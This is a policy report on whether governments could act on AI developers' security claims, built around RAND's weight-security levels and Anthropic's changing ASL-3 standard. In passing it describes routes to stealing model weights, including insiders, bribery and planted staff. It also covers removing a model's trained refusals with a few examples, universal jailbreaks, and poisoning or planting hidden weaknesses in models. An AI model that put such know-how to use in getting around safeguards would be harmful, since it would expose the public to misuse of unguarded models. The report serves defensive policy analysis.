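# What AI Developers Say About Their Own Security, and Whether Governments Could Act on It

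## Security disclosures and what makes one usable for a decision

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish statements about how well they guard those models against theft. Many of these statements appear in a frontier framework, a developer's published document on how it manages severe risks, and others appear in risk reports or in promises to governments. Each describes some part of a developer's security posture, which is all its defences against theft, tampering and insiders at a given time. The security of a model that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon matters to the public as well as to its owner, but for now officials mostly have to rely on the owner's word about it. Whether a government could base a decision on such a statement depends on what the developer claims, who can check it and what the law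 lets officials do about it.

### What a thief would take

A model's weights are the learned numbers that hold its capabilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By RAND's account, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run a copy. The estimated cost of the computing power is less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief might infer the architecture, which is the structure the model had before training, from the weights themselves.

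A stolen copy of a model escapes most of its developer's safeguards, because input and output filters, account monitoring and the power to cut off a user all run on the developer's servers. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but they are easy to remove. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cite research in which relatively few training examples removed them and left the model's capabilities intact. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the same weakness in models whose weights developers deliberately release, and add that nobody can recall the copies afterwards. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state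 attacks they knew of had never become public.

Attackers can reach a model's weights by means other than software. RAND sorted 38 routes to the weights into nine categories, including physical access to machines and what intelligence services call human intelligence (bribery, extortion, and placing a job candidate). The experts disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Physical security and staff vetting are therefore as much a part of a developer's security as encryption.

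Developers also have more than one asset worth stealing. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them in a few places and monitor the data that leaves. The methods behind the model are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found them scattered across code, documents, chat channels and people's memories, and they can leak in a conversation. A developer might reasonably protect its weights to a high standard and its methods to a lower one. The statement "our security is strong" doesn't specify which asset it covers, at which sites, or against whom.

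### Four kinds of disclosure

The shortest disclosure is a named level, such as a claim to meet level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Each level is defined by the strongest class of attacker that the defences would probably stop, so the claim describes an outcome. A developer may instead list its controls, such as encrypted storage, limits on who can read the weights, and background checks, which are means to that outcome. The list may be accurate and the defences still poor, because an attacker can exploit a gap that the list doesn't mention.

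An attestation is a formal signed statement that a requirement is met. It may contain a level or a list, but the signature means the signer can be held liable if the statement is wrong. Without an outside examiner, levels, lists and attestations are all self-assessments, a developer's judgements of its own security.

An assessor's finding comes from an independent assessment, in which a party the developer does not control examines non-public evidence. The assessment may draw on documents, interviews or a red-team exercise, an authorised simulated attack that tests defences. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, require both independence and access, since a company's account of itself lacks credibility and an outsider's often lacks access. Access was at issue in a December 2026 dispute over a *Financial Times* report that security reviews had placed OpenAI and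 Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. If Anthropic is right, the reviews were informed outside opinion, which is useful but is not an independent assessment in the sense used here.

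### Three things a government might do

A government that reads a disclosure can demand information or a fix. It can set a licence condition, which allows an activity only if the developer meets a standard. It can also impose a restriction, which forbids or limits an activity such as deploying a model or sending its weights abroad.

These acts need progressively stronger evidence because mistakes become more serious. A needless demand takes up some of a sound developer's staff time. Wrongly granting a licence lets a weakly defended model go ahead with official approval, and wrongly refusing one holds up a lawful business. A restriction takes away something the developer already had, so the developer will probably contest it, and officials need proof that survives a challenge. The burden of proof also shifts, because an applicant for a licence usually has to make its own case, whereas a government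 usually has to justify a ban. Brundage and colleagues reason similarly about audits: how much assurance a given use requires depends partly on the cost of the audit and partly on the consequences of an error.

A reasonable argument against this ordering is that nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a government that waits for strong proof of bad security may get it only after a theft. This supports a short restriction based on thin evidence while someone investigates. It gives much less support to a lasting restriction, because the investigation can supply the missing evidence.

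### Four tests

Every disclosure and every legal regime in the sections that follow faces the same four questions:

1. *Specificity.* Is the claim specific enough to be false?
2. *Checking.* Can someone outside the developer check it?
3. *Relevance.* Would a different answer change the decision?
4. *Authority.* Does anyone have the power to act on it?

A lot of published security language is not specific enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise of controls that will make theft of its weights "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and "eventually" for state-level ones. The promise takes effect only if the developer itself observes evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. The raters gave it 0% for having a quantitative threshold, which seems fair. A successful theft would not refute the promise, since difficult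 things sometimes happen, and "eventually" has no date. A usable version would name the asset, the sites, the class of attacker and the date. It should name the sites because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a developer can run a well-defended public service while the storage behind it is comparatively exposed.

Checking companies' security claims is a separate problem, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how far public documents help. Beginning in 2023, sixteen companies made loosely worded promises to the White House. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them about model weights: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Based on what companies had published by the end of 2024, the average score on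 weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence. A company with excellent defences that published nothing about them would score the same as one with no defences, so the scores reflect what outsiders can see more than how secure the companies are.

Inside access is not enough either. Gekker and colleagues write that regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with existing security standards, and they want audits to test what a developer has actually implemented, not only its paperwork. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells such assessments, so their support for more assessments deserves less weight, but their claim that regulators lack verification methods holds up regardless.

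A disclosure is decision-relevant if a different answer would lead the government to act differently. If an official would issue the same permit whatever security level a developer named, the disclosure has no bearing on the permit. The simplest test is whether the government has the authority to act. The White House commitments carried no penalties and, as Wang and colleagues note, no mechanism for monitoring them. Even if an official had proved that a company was breaking its promise to protect model weights, the commitments would have given the official no way to enforce it.

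### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 40% of developers meet a security standard. Of those, 95% say they meet it. Of the rest, 70% also say they do, some out of optimism and some deliberately. An auditor examines every developer that made the claim, and passes 90% of those that meet the standard and 15% of those that don't. The counts for a thousand developers are as follows.

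| | Meet the standard | Fall short | Chance that one of them meets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All developers | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Claim to meet it | 380 | 420 | about 48% |
| Claim it and pass the audit | 342 | 63 | about 84% |
| Claim it and fail the audit | 38 | 357 | about 10% |
| Make no claim | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The claim raises the probability that a developer meets the standard by less than eight points, because developers that don't meet it make the claim nearly as often as those that do. The strength of a piece of evidence is how often it appears when the standard is met, divided by how often it appears when the standard is not met. That ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, for the claim and 0.90/0.15, or 6, for the audit. Multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 3 by both ratios gives about 5.4 to 1, which is the 84% in the table.

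If the regulator grants a licence only when it is at least 80% sure, it refuses at 40% and 48% and grants at 84%, so only the audit changes the decision. An 80% threshold is right if a wrongly granted licence does four times the harm of a wrongly refused one. In general, the break-even probability is G/(G + R), where G is the harm from wrongly granting a licence and R is the harm from wrongly refusing one.

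The claim is no more useful for the other two acts. A regulator that makes a demand whenever the chance of a shortfall exceeds 20% would question the claimants, whose chance is about 52%, along with everyone else. If a restriction required 95% confidence that a developer fell short, even a failed audit would not be enough, because it raises the chance to only about 90%. The government would need more evidence, such as a red-team exercise.

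In this example, silence is the most informative thing a developer can offer unaided, because it cuts the probability from 40% to 10%. Real admissions are informative in a similar way. Faisal reports that Anthropic, in an August 2026 risk report, described nation-state attackers using novel chains of attack as outside the scope of its current safeguards, which a company has little motive to make up.

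Penalties for false claims change the first ratio. Suppose a law cuts the share of unsound developers that claim compliance from 70% to 20%, while sound developers claim it as often as before. A claim then raises the probability that a developer is sound to 76%, just short of the threshold. If the share fell below roughly 16%, the claim alone would be enough for a licence, and at 10% it would be slightly stronger evidence than the audit.

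Penalties for false security claims depend on someone checking the claims. A developer that expects to gain $50 million from a false claim, and thinks it has a one in twenty chance of being caught, loses on average only if the fine exceeds $1 billion. If every claimant is audited and the audits catch 85% of false claims, the necessary fine falls to about $59 million.

Liability for false claims also does little about sincere error. If half of the 420 developers making false claims believe them, and the law deters only the other half, 64% of the remaining claims are true. The threat of liability may push some of the sincere developers to check more carefully before they sign, which is arguably the greatest benefit of an attestation. It may also discourage developers with sound security but cautious lawyers from making the claim, which would again make the claim weaker evidence of security.

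Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors reach the same result and whether organisations that score well later have fewer incidents. Until someone does those studies, an audit's ratio of 6 is an assumption, like the other numbers.

### Openness against security

Publishing more detail would make security claims easier to check, but some of that detail would help a thief. RAND accepts that security teams know things they cannot responsibly share outside the company, but warns that a process run entirely inside the company leaves the public exposed to one team's idiosyncratic view. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that security concerns may explain some of the lack of disclosure they found, though they think companies could probably disclose somewhat more without weakening their security.

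A regulator learns a lot, and a thief rather little, from knowing that an outside team tested the defences, and when, at which sites and against which class of attacker. Network layouts, unpatched weaknesses and the names of staff with access to the weights are far more useful to a thief. The usual solution is to give different readers different levels of detail. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or a redacted report and giving the full one to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Gekker and colleagues suggest using assessors with security clearances and strict rules for handling data, and argue that a developer's wish for confidentiality should not limit what the assessors examine.

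Under such an arrangement, the public trusts the assessor instead of the developer, and needs to know how much trust is justified. An assurance level is meant to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the access and evidence behind it. A regulator that holds every developer's full report also creates a new target for attackers. Gekker and colleagues make the same point about shared databases of security incidents, which they would defend as high-value assets.

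A government needs to know if a developer cannot keep out a capable state, and publishing that finding would also show other governments where to attack. Officials could withhold it until the developer has fixed the problem. But Bengio and colleagues expect fixes to facilities and hardware supply chains to take years, and in the meantime the public would still be relying on the developer's own account.

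## The RAND security levels and what a claimed level asserts

A claim such as "we meet SL3" refers to a scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024). Its five levels run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. RAND wanted to give developers and policymakers a shared language for threats, defences and results. They now have one, but a developer can claim the same level in two different senses, and whether anyone could prove the claim false depends on which sense the developer means.

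### How RAND built the scale

The researchers read the existing literature and interviewed 32 experts (their conclusion says 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight as senior security staff and six in other senior posts. Six more were information security specialists from the national security side of government, six were prominent security experts from industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two were experts on insider threats. The company staff knew the defences from the inside, but they also had an interest in what would count as adequate, because the scale grades companies like theirs. RAND published only combined judgements, so readers can't tell whether company staff were more lenient than the government specialists.

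The researchers drew the list of 38 routes to the weights from the interviews and the literature. They included a route if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each of five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on, with 5 meaning more than 80%.

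The scores are less precise than the percentages make them look. Each describes a single operation by the most capable attacker in its class against an average technology company with basic defences. Success means making useful progress towards the weights, which may fall well short of taking them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the published scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not mathematical averages.

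The scores are rough, but they helped decide what went into each level. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route the defence blocks. Bribing an employee scores 1 for a lone professional hacker and 4 for the class that includes crime syndicates, so by this rule defences against bribery begin at SL3. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for the same class and 3 for a leading state agency, so specific defences against that begin at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists of defences over several rounds of consultation, compromising where experts disagreed.

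### Five attackers and five levels

Operational capacity (OC) is RAND's term for an attacker's resources and skill. Each security level is defined by the OC class with the same number. The table below describes the upper limit of each class, and each class also has the abilities of the classes in the rows above it.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
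| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools, no access to the target | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
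| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | SL5 |

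An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random. An SL2 system can likely thwart most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. SL3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, including well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped these attackers because stopping any of them takes a similar investment. The SL3 measures are meant to stop all of them, so a developer that can keep out a syndicate but not its own staff is not at SL3.

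An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions, and the top states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. The definition of SL5 is more tentative. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

None of the definitions attaches a number to "likely" or specifies how many attempts the system must withstand. Suppose a developer's defences stop 90% of the standard operations a state might run against it, which sounds like SL4. If the state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A state that can run more than a hundred operations a year can direct ten of them at one company. A claim that specified a period, such as two years of expected attacks, would be much easier to evaluate.

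The levels are also far apart. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, and the classes are thresholds on a continuum. Two developers might both be at SL2 even if a thief would need $20,000 to take one's weights and $900,000 to take the other's.

### What the benchmarks contain

Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for a system at that level. Each list includes the measures from the levels below it. The SL1 and SL2 benchmarks are mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, prompt software updates and encrypted storage. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

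At SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff work through interfaces or isolated rooms that make copying hard. No more than 20 people can copy the weights. Staff with access go through extensive screening every six months, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. An elite outside team, given employee credentials and the system's design, tries to break in. The developer also maintains two independent layers of defence, each meant to hold if the other fails completely. The benchmark includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the US requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and those planned for the top level of CMMC 2.0, a Defense Department certification scheme that was unfinished in 2024.

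At SL4, the weights are kept on machines that are physically separate from everything else, and hardware caps how much data can leave. Where the technology is available, confidential computing lets chips protect the weights even during use. The system has four independent layers of defence, and the security team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level attackers. The outside standards include FedRAMP High, the top tier of the US government's security programme for cloud services, and the Defense Department's programme for vetting people who work with nuclear weapons.

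Under SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, or inside tamperproof hardware that can run the model but cannot output the weights. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. The developer maintains eight independent layers of defence. If a critical service fails and the only quick repair would break a security rule, the developer leaves the service down. Protection must match what the US government requires for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence.

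RAND took the measures from these standards but not the official checking. SL3 doesn't require the CMMC assessment that defence contractors face, SL4 doesn't necessarily require FedRAMP certification, and SL5 doesn't require government accreditation. From SL2 upwards, the benchmark includes a review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation, but the developer doesn't have to show the results to any government.

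### Two meanings of "SL3"

A developer that claims SL3 may mean that it has put the listed measures in place, or that a syndicate or an insider would probably fail to steal the weights. RAND defines the level by the attacker's failure, and the measures are an estimate of what is needed to stop the attacker. That estimate can be wrong for a particular company, as two invented examples show.

Company A has every measure on the SL3 list. As the benchmark recommends, its staff can reach the weights only through an interface that the security team reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. A second layer of defence, an alarm, detects unusual transfers. Both layers passed their last test, but the reviewers missed a flaw in the interface. A disgruntled researcher, the kind of attacker that SL3 should stop, finds the flaw and copies the weights over several weeks. The alarm doesn't go off because the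 researcher's job already involves large transfers.

Company B keeps the weights of its unreleased model on disconnected machines in a guarded room. Only six carefully vetted people may enter, and never alone. Ten professionals with $1 million and several months would probably fail to steal the weights. But Company B has a security team of nine, and the SL3 benchmark calls for at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. It also lacks honeypots (decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them), which the benchmark includes even though many experts believe they are ineffective. Company B has arguably reached SL3 without having all the measures. RAND allows for such cases by distinguishing organisations that consistently fall short from those that achieve similar goals in a slightly different way.

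The benchmark is therefore more useful for exposing poor security than for proving good security. A developer that lacks a dozen of the measures very probably has a serious gap, but one that has them all may still have a gap.

A government would find the list easier to enforce than a claim that attackers would fail, which nobody can check by counting. An inspector can count the people with permission to copy the weights and compare the number with 20.

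A red-team exercise is the closest thing to a direct test of the outcome, but a realistic one takes about the same resources as the attack it imitates. An SL3 exercise needs up to ten professionals, several months and $1 million, which a company that spends billions on computing can afford. An SL4 exercise needs 100 people for a year, with legal powers that no private tester has. An OC5-scale exercise could cost $1 billion. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the report's lead author, proposes quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA, because commercial testers cannot reproduce states' advanced techniques.

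A clean result is also only partial evidence. If attackers had an even chance of success in each exercise, all three of three attempts would still fail one time in eight. For a licence condition at SL3, a regulator would do best to require both the measures and the exercise, since each can reveal weaknesses that the other does not. At SL4 and above, without help from state agencies, officials would have to infer the outcome mostly from the measures and expert opinion.

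### RAND's own caveats

RAND says that the benchmarks for its security levels should inform a security team's decisions without overriding them, and that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also calls the task of assessing which real systems conform to a level challenging and even controversial. A legislature could still adopt the benchmarks, but it would have to add a good deal of detail. Some measures include specific numbers, such as the seven days that SL3 allows for installing critical updates on production systems. Others depend on words such as "substantial", "frequent" and "significant", whose meaning a developer could dispute.

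The levels also don't specify which models need which protection, so an official who learns that a developer is at SL2 can't tell from the scale whether that is adequate. The level affects a decision only after a law, a licence or the developer's own frontier framework sets a required level for a kind of model, and RAND can't enforce any of these.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There were also some who insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and others who found this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. If a government restricted a developer for falling short of SL4, both sides could call respectable expert witnesses.

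The threat may also be larger than the scores suggest. The researchers assume that capable states know of attack routes that nobody has listed. They mostly considered foreign states stealing in secret. A developer would find it significantly harder to protect its weights than the analysis implies if its own country's intelligence services used state power against domestic organisations.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and the special hardware for running a model without exposing its weights did not exist. Nevo later wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an attacker, and proposed a government-owned data centre that would cost tens of billions of dollars. A developer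 that claims SL5 for a model it serves to the public should therefore have to explain what it built to reach that level. The claim would be more plausible for a copy kept offline. The developer should also specify whether it means RAND's benchmark or the separate SL5 Standard of 2026.

### Three common wordings

Developers can link themselves to a security level in several ways, and the verb they choose greatly affects what an official could disprove.

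| Wording | What would make it false | What it could still conceal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Meets SL3" | A missing measure, or evidence that an OC3 attacker would probably succeed, depending on the meaning | A flaw in a measure that is in place |
| "Generally aligned with SL3" | Missing measures across much of the list | A single gap that leads straight to the weights |
| "Based on recommendations in the RAND report" | Proof that the developer took nothing from the report | Almost any weakness |

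Of the three claims, only "meets SL3" could be refuted by a single fact. If the developer means that it has the SL3 measures in place, and 35 people can copy the weights, the claim is false. If the developer means that it has achieved the SL3 outcome, it can reply that those 35 people are trustworthy, and the dispute is then about whether an attacker could corrupt one of them. Before relying on the claim, an official should ask the developer to state in writing which meaning it intends, so that it can't switch later.

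"Generally aligned with" has no threshold. A developer with 90% of the measures could fairly use the phrase, and perhaps so could one with 70%. A larger problem is that the share of measures in place doesn't show how secure the weights are. RAND gives the example of a system whose security is comprehensive except that extra, less secure copies of the weights exist. That system is closely aligned with the benchmark by count, but a thief could still steal the weights by taking one of those copies.

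"Based on recommendations in" describes where a developer got its ideas. The SL1 benchmark includes screens that lock after a short period of inactivity, so a company that read the report and set its screens to lock could use the phrase truthfully. The phrase could not support a licence condition or a restriction, but it could support a demand, because an official could ask which recommendations the developer adopted, which it rejected and why.

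Each of these wordings also leaves out which system the level applies to. RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. An official could use a claim more like this one, every part of which an inspector could check: "On 1 November, every copy of this model's weights, in training, research and public service, had all the SL3 measures except honeypots. An outside team with employee credentials spent four months trying to steal the weights and failed."

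### Whether a level keeps its meaning

The attacker classes are defined by people, time and money, and AI changes how much attackers can accomplish with them. If "several weeks" means one month and "several months" means four, OC2 amounts to about one person-month of skilled work, OC3 to about 40 and OC4 to 1,200. Each step multiplies the labour by 30 or 40, so software that let one hacker do the work of 30 would move many attackers up by about one class, measured by labour alone.

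AI would probably blur the line between OC2 and OC3 attackers sooner than the line between OC3 and OC4, because the first depends more on skill and labour. OC4 attackers also have legal cover, access to communications networks and officers trained to recruit or threaten people, and software gives a criminal gang little of that. A developer that settled for SL2 because syndicates seemed unlikely to target it may face lone hackers whose capabilities are closer to a syndicate's.

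How this affects an existing claim depends on how one reads the definition. If OC3 means ten professionals with the tools of the day, SL3 gets harder to achieve every year, and a claim that was true in 2024 can become false even if the developer changes nothing. The claim stays true if OC3 means what ten professionals could do in 2024, but it covers fewer real attackers over time. RAND didn't explicitly choose between these readings, but its feasibility scores describe conditions at the time, and it flagged attacks whose nature could change very rapidly. Reading the definition with current tools is more useful to a government, because officials need to know which attackers would succeed now. Under that reading, a claim needs a date and should expire.

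The measures also become less effective over time. For SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving the protected machines in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. At that rate, a full copy takes 20 years. But compressed weights can perform well, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. If a developer instead based its cap on the stored size, a thief who needed only a tenth of the data would finish in two years. Better compression would shorten the time further, even if the developer's hardware stayed the same.

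Nevo expects AI to empower less-resourced attackers and thinks defenders may fall behind, because they need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they can adopt a new tool. The argument is reasonable, although the essay contains no measurements of AI-assisted attacks. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the 2024 definitions with the same headcounts and budgets, but warned that their assessments would need revisiting as the threat evolved. Anyone comparing a 2024 claim with a 2026 one therefore has to consider what attackers could do in each year.

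### What a claim about weights leaves out

The 2024 levels cover the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. They don't cover sabotage, tampering or the misuse of a model through legitimate accounts, though some of the measures can help against these too. This matters because an attacker may prefer to alter a model and leave it in place. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness for use in wartime. The weakness wouldn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has less commercial reason to look for it.

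The levels also don't cover the methods behind the model. A July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calls these methods algorithmic insights and applies the same approach to them. Twenty experts took part in a May 2025 workshop, half of them remotely, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. Most participants came from security engineering, security leadership, intelligence work or hardware, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the findings are probably more reliable about how thieves operate than about how much security restrictions would slow research.

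The report identifies 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier framework. The six new ones are former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and training data that an attacker has poisoned so that a model leaks information it contains. Most of these exploit people's ability to remember an idea and repeat it.

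Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as the original levels, which they rename WSL1 to WSL5. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, labelled documents and a ban on personal devices for AI research. ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption and limits remote work to approved fixed locations. ISL5 ends remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. Some experts doubted that the highest levels justified the harm to productivity and culture, and the researchers leave that judgement to each organisation.

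Stolen insights can matter more than a stolen model. Newer models will overtake the stolen one, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of insights could reach the same performance with roughly an eighth of the computing power.

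Each insight level includes the measures of the weight level with the same number, so a developer that truthfully claims the ISL3 measures has the WSL3 measures too. The reverse doesn't hold, since a developer may choose WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. The level an official should ask about depends on the danger. If the worry is that terrorists might run an existing model without its safeguards, the weight level matters most. If a rival state might use stolen methods to build the next model, the insight level matters at least as much, and a developer that publishes only "SL4" hasn't stated its insight level.

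## What developers have published about their own security

Anthropic measures its security against its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. Despite the similar name, RAND's SL3 covers different attackers. An SL3 system should stop insiders, while the current ASL-3 standard does not cover any insider who can get access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic has rewritten its standard several times since 2023, and the successive versions show how a developer can change a security commitment once it has to meet it.

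### From a list of measures to a list of attackers

Anthropic's frontier framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first took effect in September 2023. At ASL-3, developers were to harden their security against non-state attackers and provide "some defense against state-level attackers". As a preview of the measures this would take, the policy listed storing sensitive weights centrally, letting staff reach them only through managed interfaces, searching the premises for intruders and setting decoys. Anthropic also promised that, once RAND's report on weight security came out, it would publish a fuller list of the measures it had implemented.

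RAND published its report in May 2024. Anthropic replaced its policy that October, and critics on an online forum pointed out that the list had never appeared. The new policy had fewer measures and more detail about attackers. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the groups this covered: hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and states that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic had therefore narrowed its promise of some defence against states to cover only attacks that weren't aimed at Anthropic in particular.

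On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) also published a description of its planned ASL-3 security under 17 headings. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and would need a colleague's approval. Decoys would include fake model weights, and specialists would sweep offices for listening devices. The description partly answers the critics, since it is more detailed than most of what developers publish. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding, and although it wrote that many of the measures were already in place, it did not identify them.

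One of the critics welcomed the description and later dropped the demand for binding lists. The critic now argued that nobody yet knows which controls will matter most, so a developer that commits to particular ones will waste effort. It would do better, in the critic's view, to commit to a process, with outside auditors if the commitment is to be strong. That is a good argument against fixing future controls in advance, but it doesn't excuse the missing list, because Anthropic had promised to list measures it had already implemented, and listing them wouldn't commit it to any future controls.

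### May 2025: the standard takes effect and its scope narrows

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company acted because its coming models were increasingly likely to need the protection. Anthropic's announcement mentioned more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and named a few of them. A second person has to authorise access to model weights, and employees' computers run only pre-approved software. Anthropic singled out one control as more specific to protecting weights, a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the places where it stores them.

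The protection this gives depends on how tight the limit is and how far an attacker can compress the weights, as with the cap in RAND's SL4 benchmark. Anthropic didn't disclose the limit in its announcement.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in the policy. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and any insider whom a state had compromised. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider much more broadly than the term suggests, as anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

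Anthropic gives two reasons for the amendment in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The main danger at ASL-3 is that a model might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, which becomes serious when many people can use the model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, is more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so these employees don't change the risk much.

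The first reason overlooks what a thief might do with the weights. An employee who posts them online gives everyone an unguarded copy, and Anthropic can't withdraw it the way it can patch a jailbreak. The second reason is less convincing because, as critics noted, many outsiders can hack an insider, and anyone who takes over an engineer's account gets that engineer's access. Requiring a second person to approve access partly addresses this, because the attacker then has to deceive or compromise two people. How well the rule works depends on its exceptions, and Anthropic redacted part of its description of the rule in the February 2026 report.

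Some critics presumed that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it, and Anthropic recorded the change publicly. For a government, the motive matters less than a developer's ability to narrow its own standard eight days before applying it. If a licence had required Anthropic to comply with "its published security standard", the change would have weakened that condition without any official agreeing to it. A licence that relies on a company's framework should specify a dated version.

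A separate dispute concerns Anthropic's cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a promise to keep out corporate espionage teams must include teams at those three companies. An Anthropic employee replied that they believed the company was highly protected against the groups it had listed, including partners' staff with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to weights. The employee added that they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Another participant thought it would be reasonable not to defend against large American competitors, as long as Anthropic stated this in its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic still listed corporate espionage among the threats it defends against, with no exception for its cloud providers.

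### What Anthropic claims in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research.

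Anthropic's own plans for those models don't include SL4. For the weapons-capable models, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses. For models that automate research, it promises ambitious security research and comprehensive monitoring of its own development work. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected the next standard, ASL-4, to protect weights from state-level adversaries. That aim now appears only among the recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others with weaker protections went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

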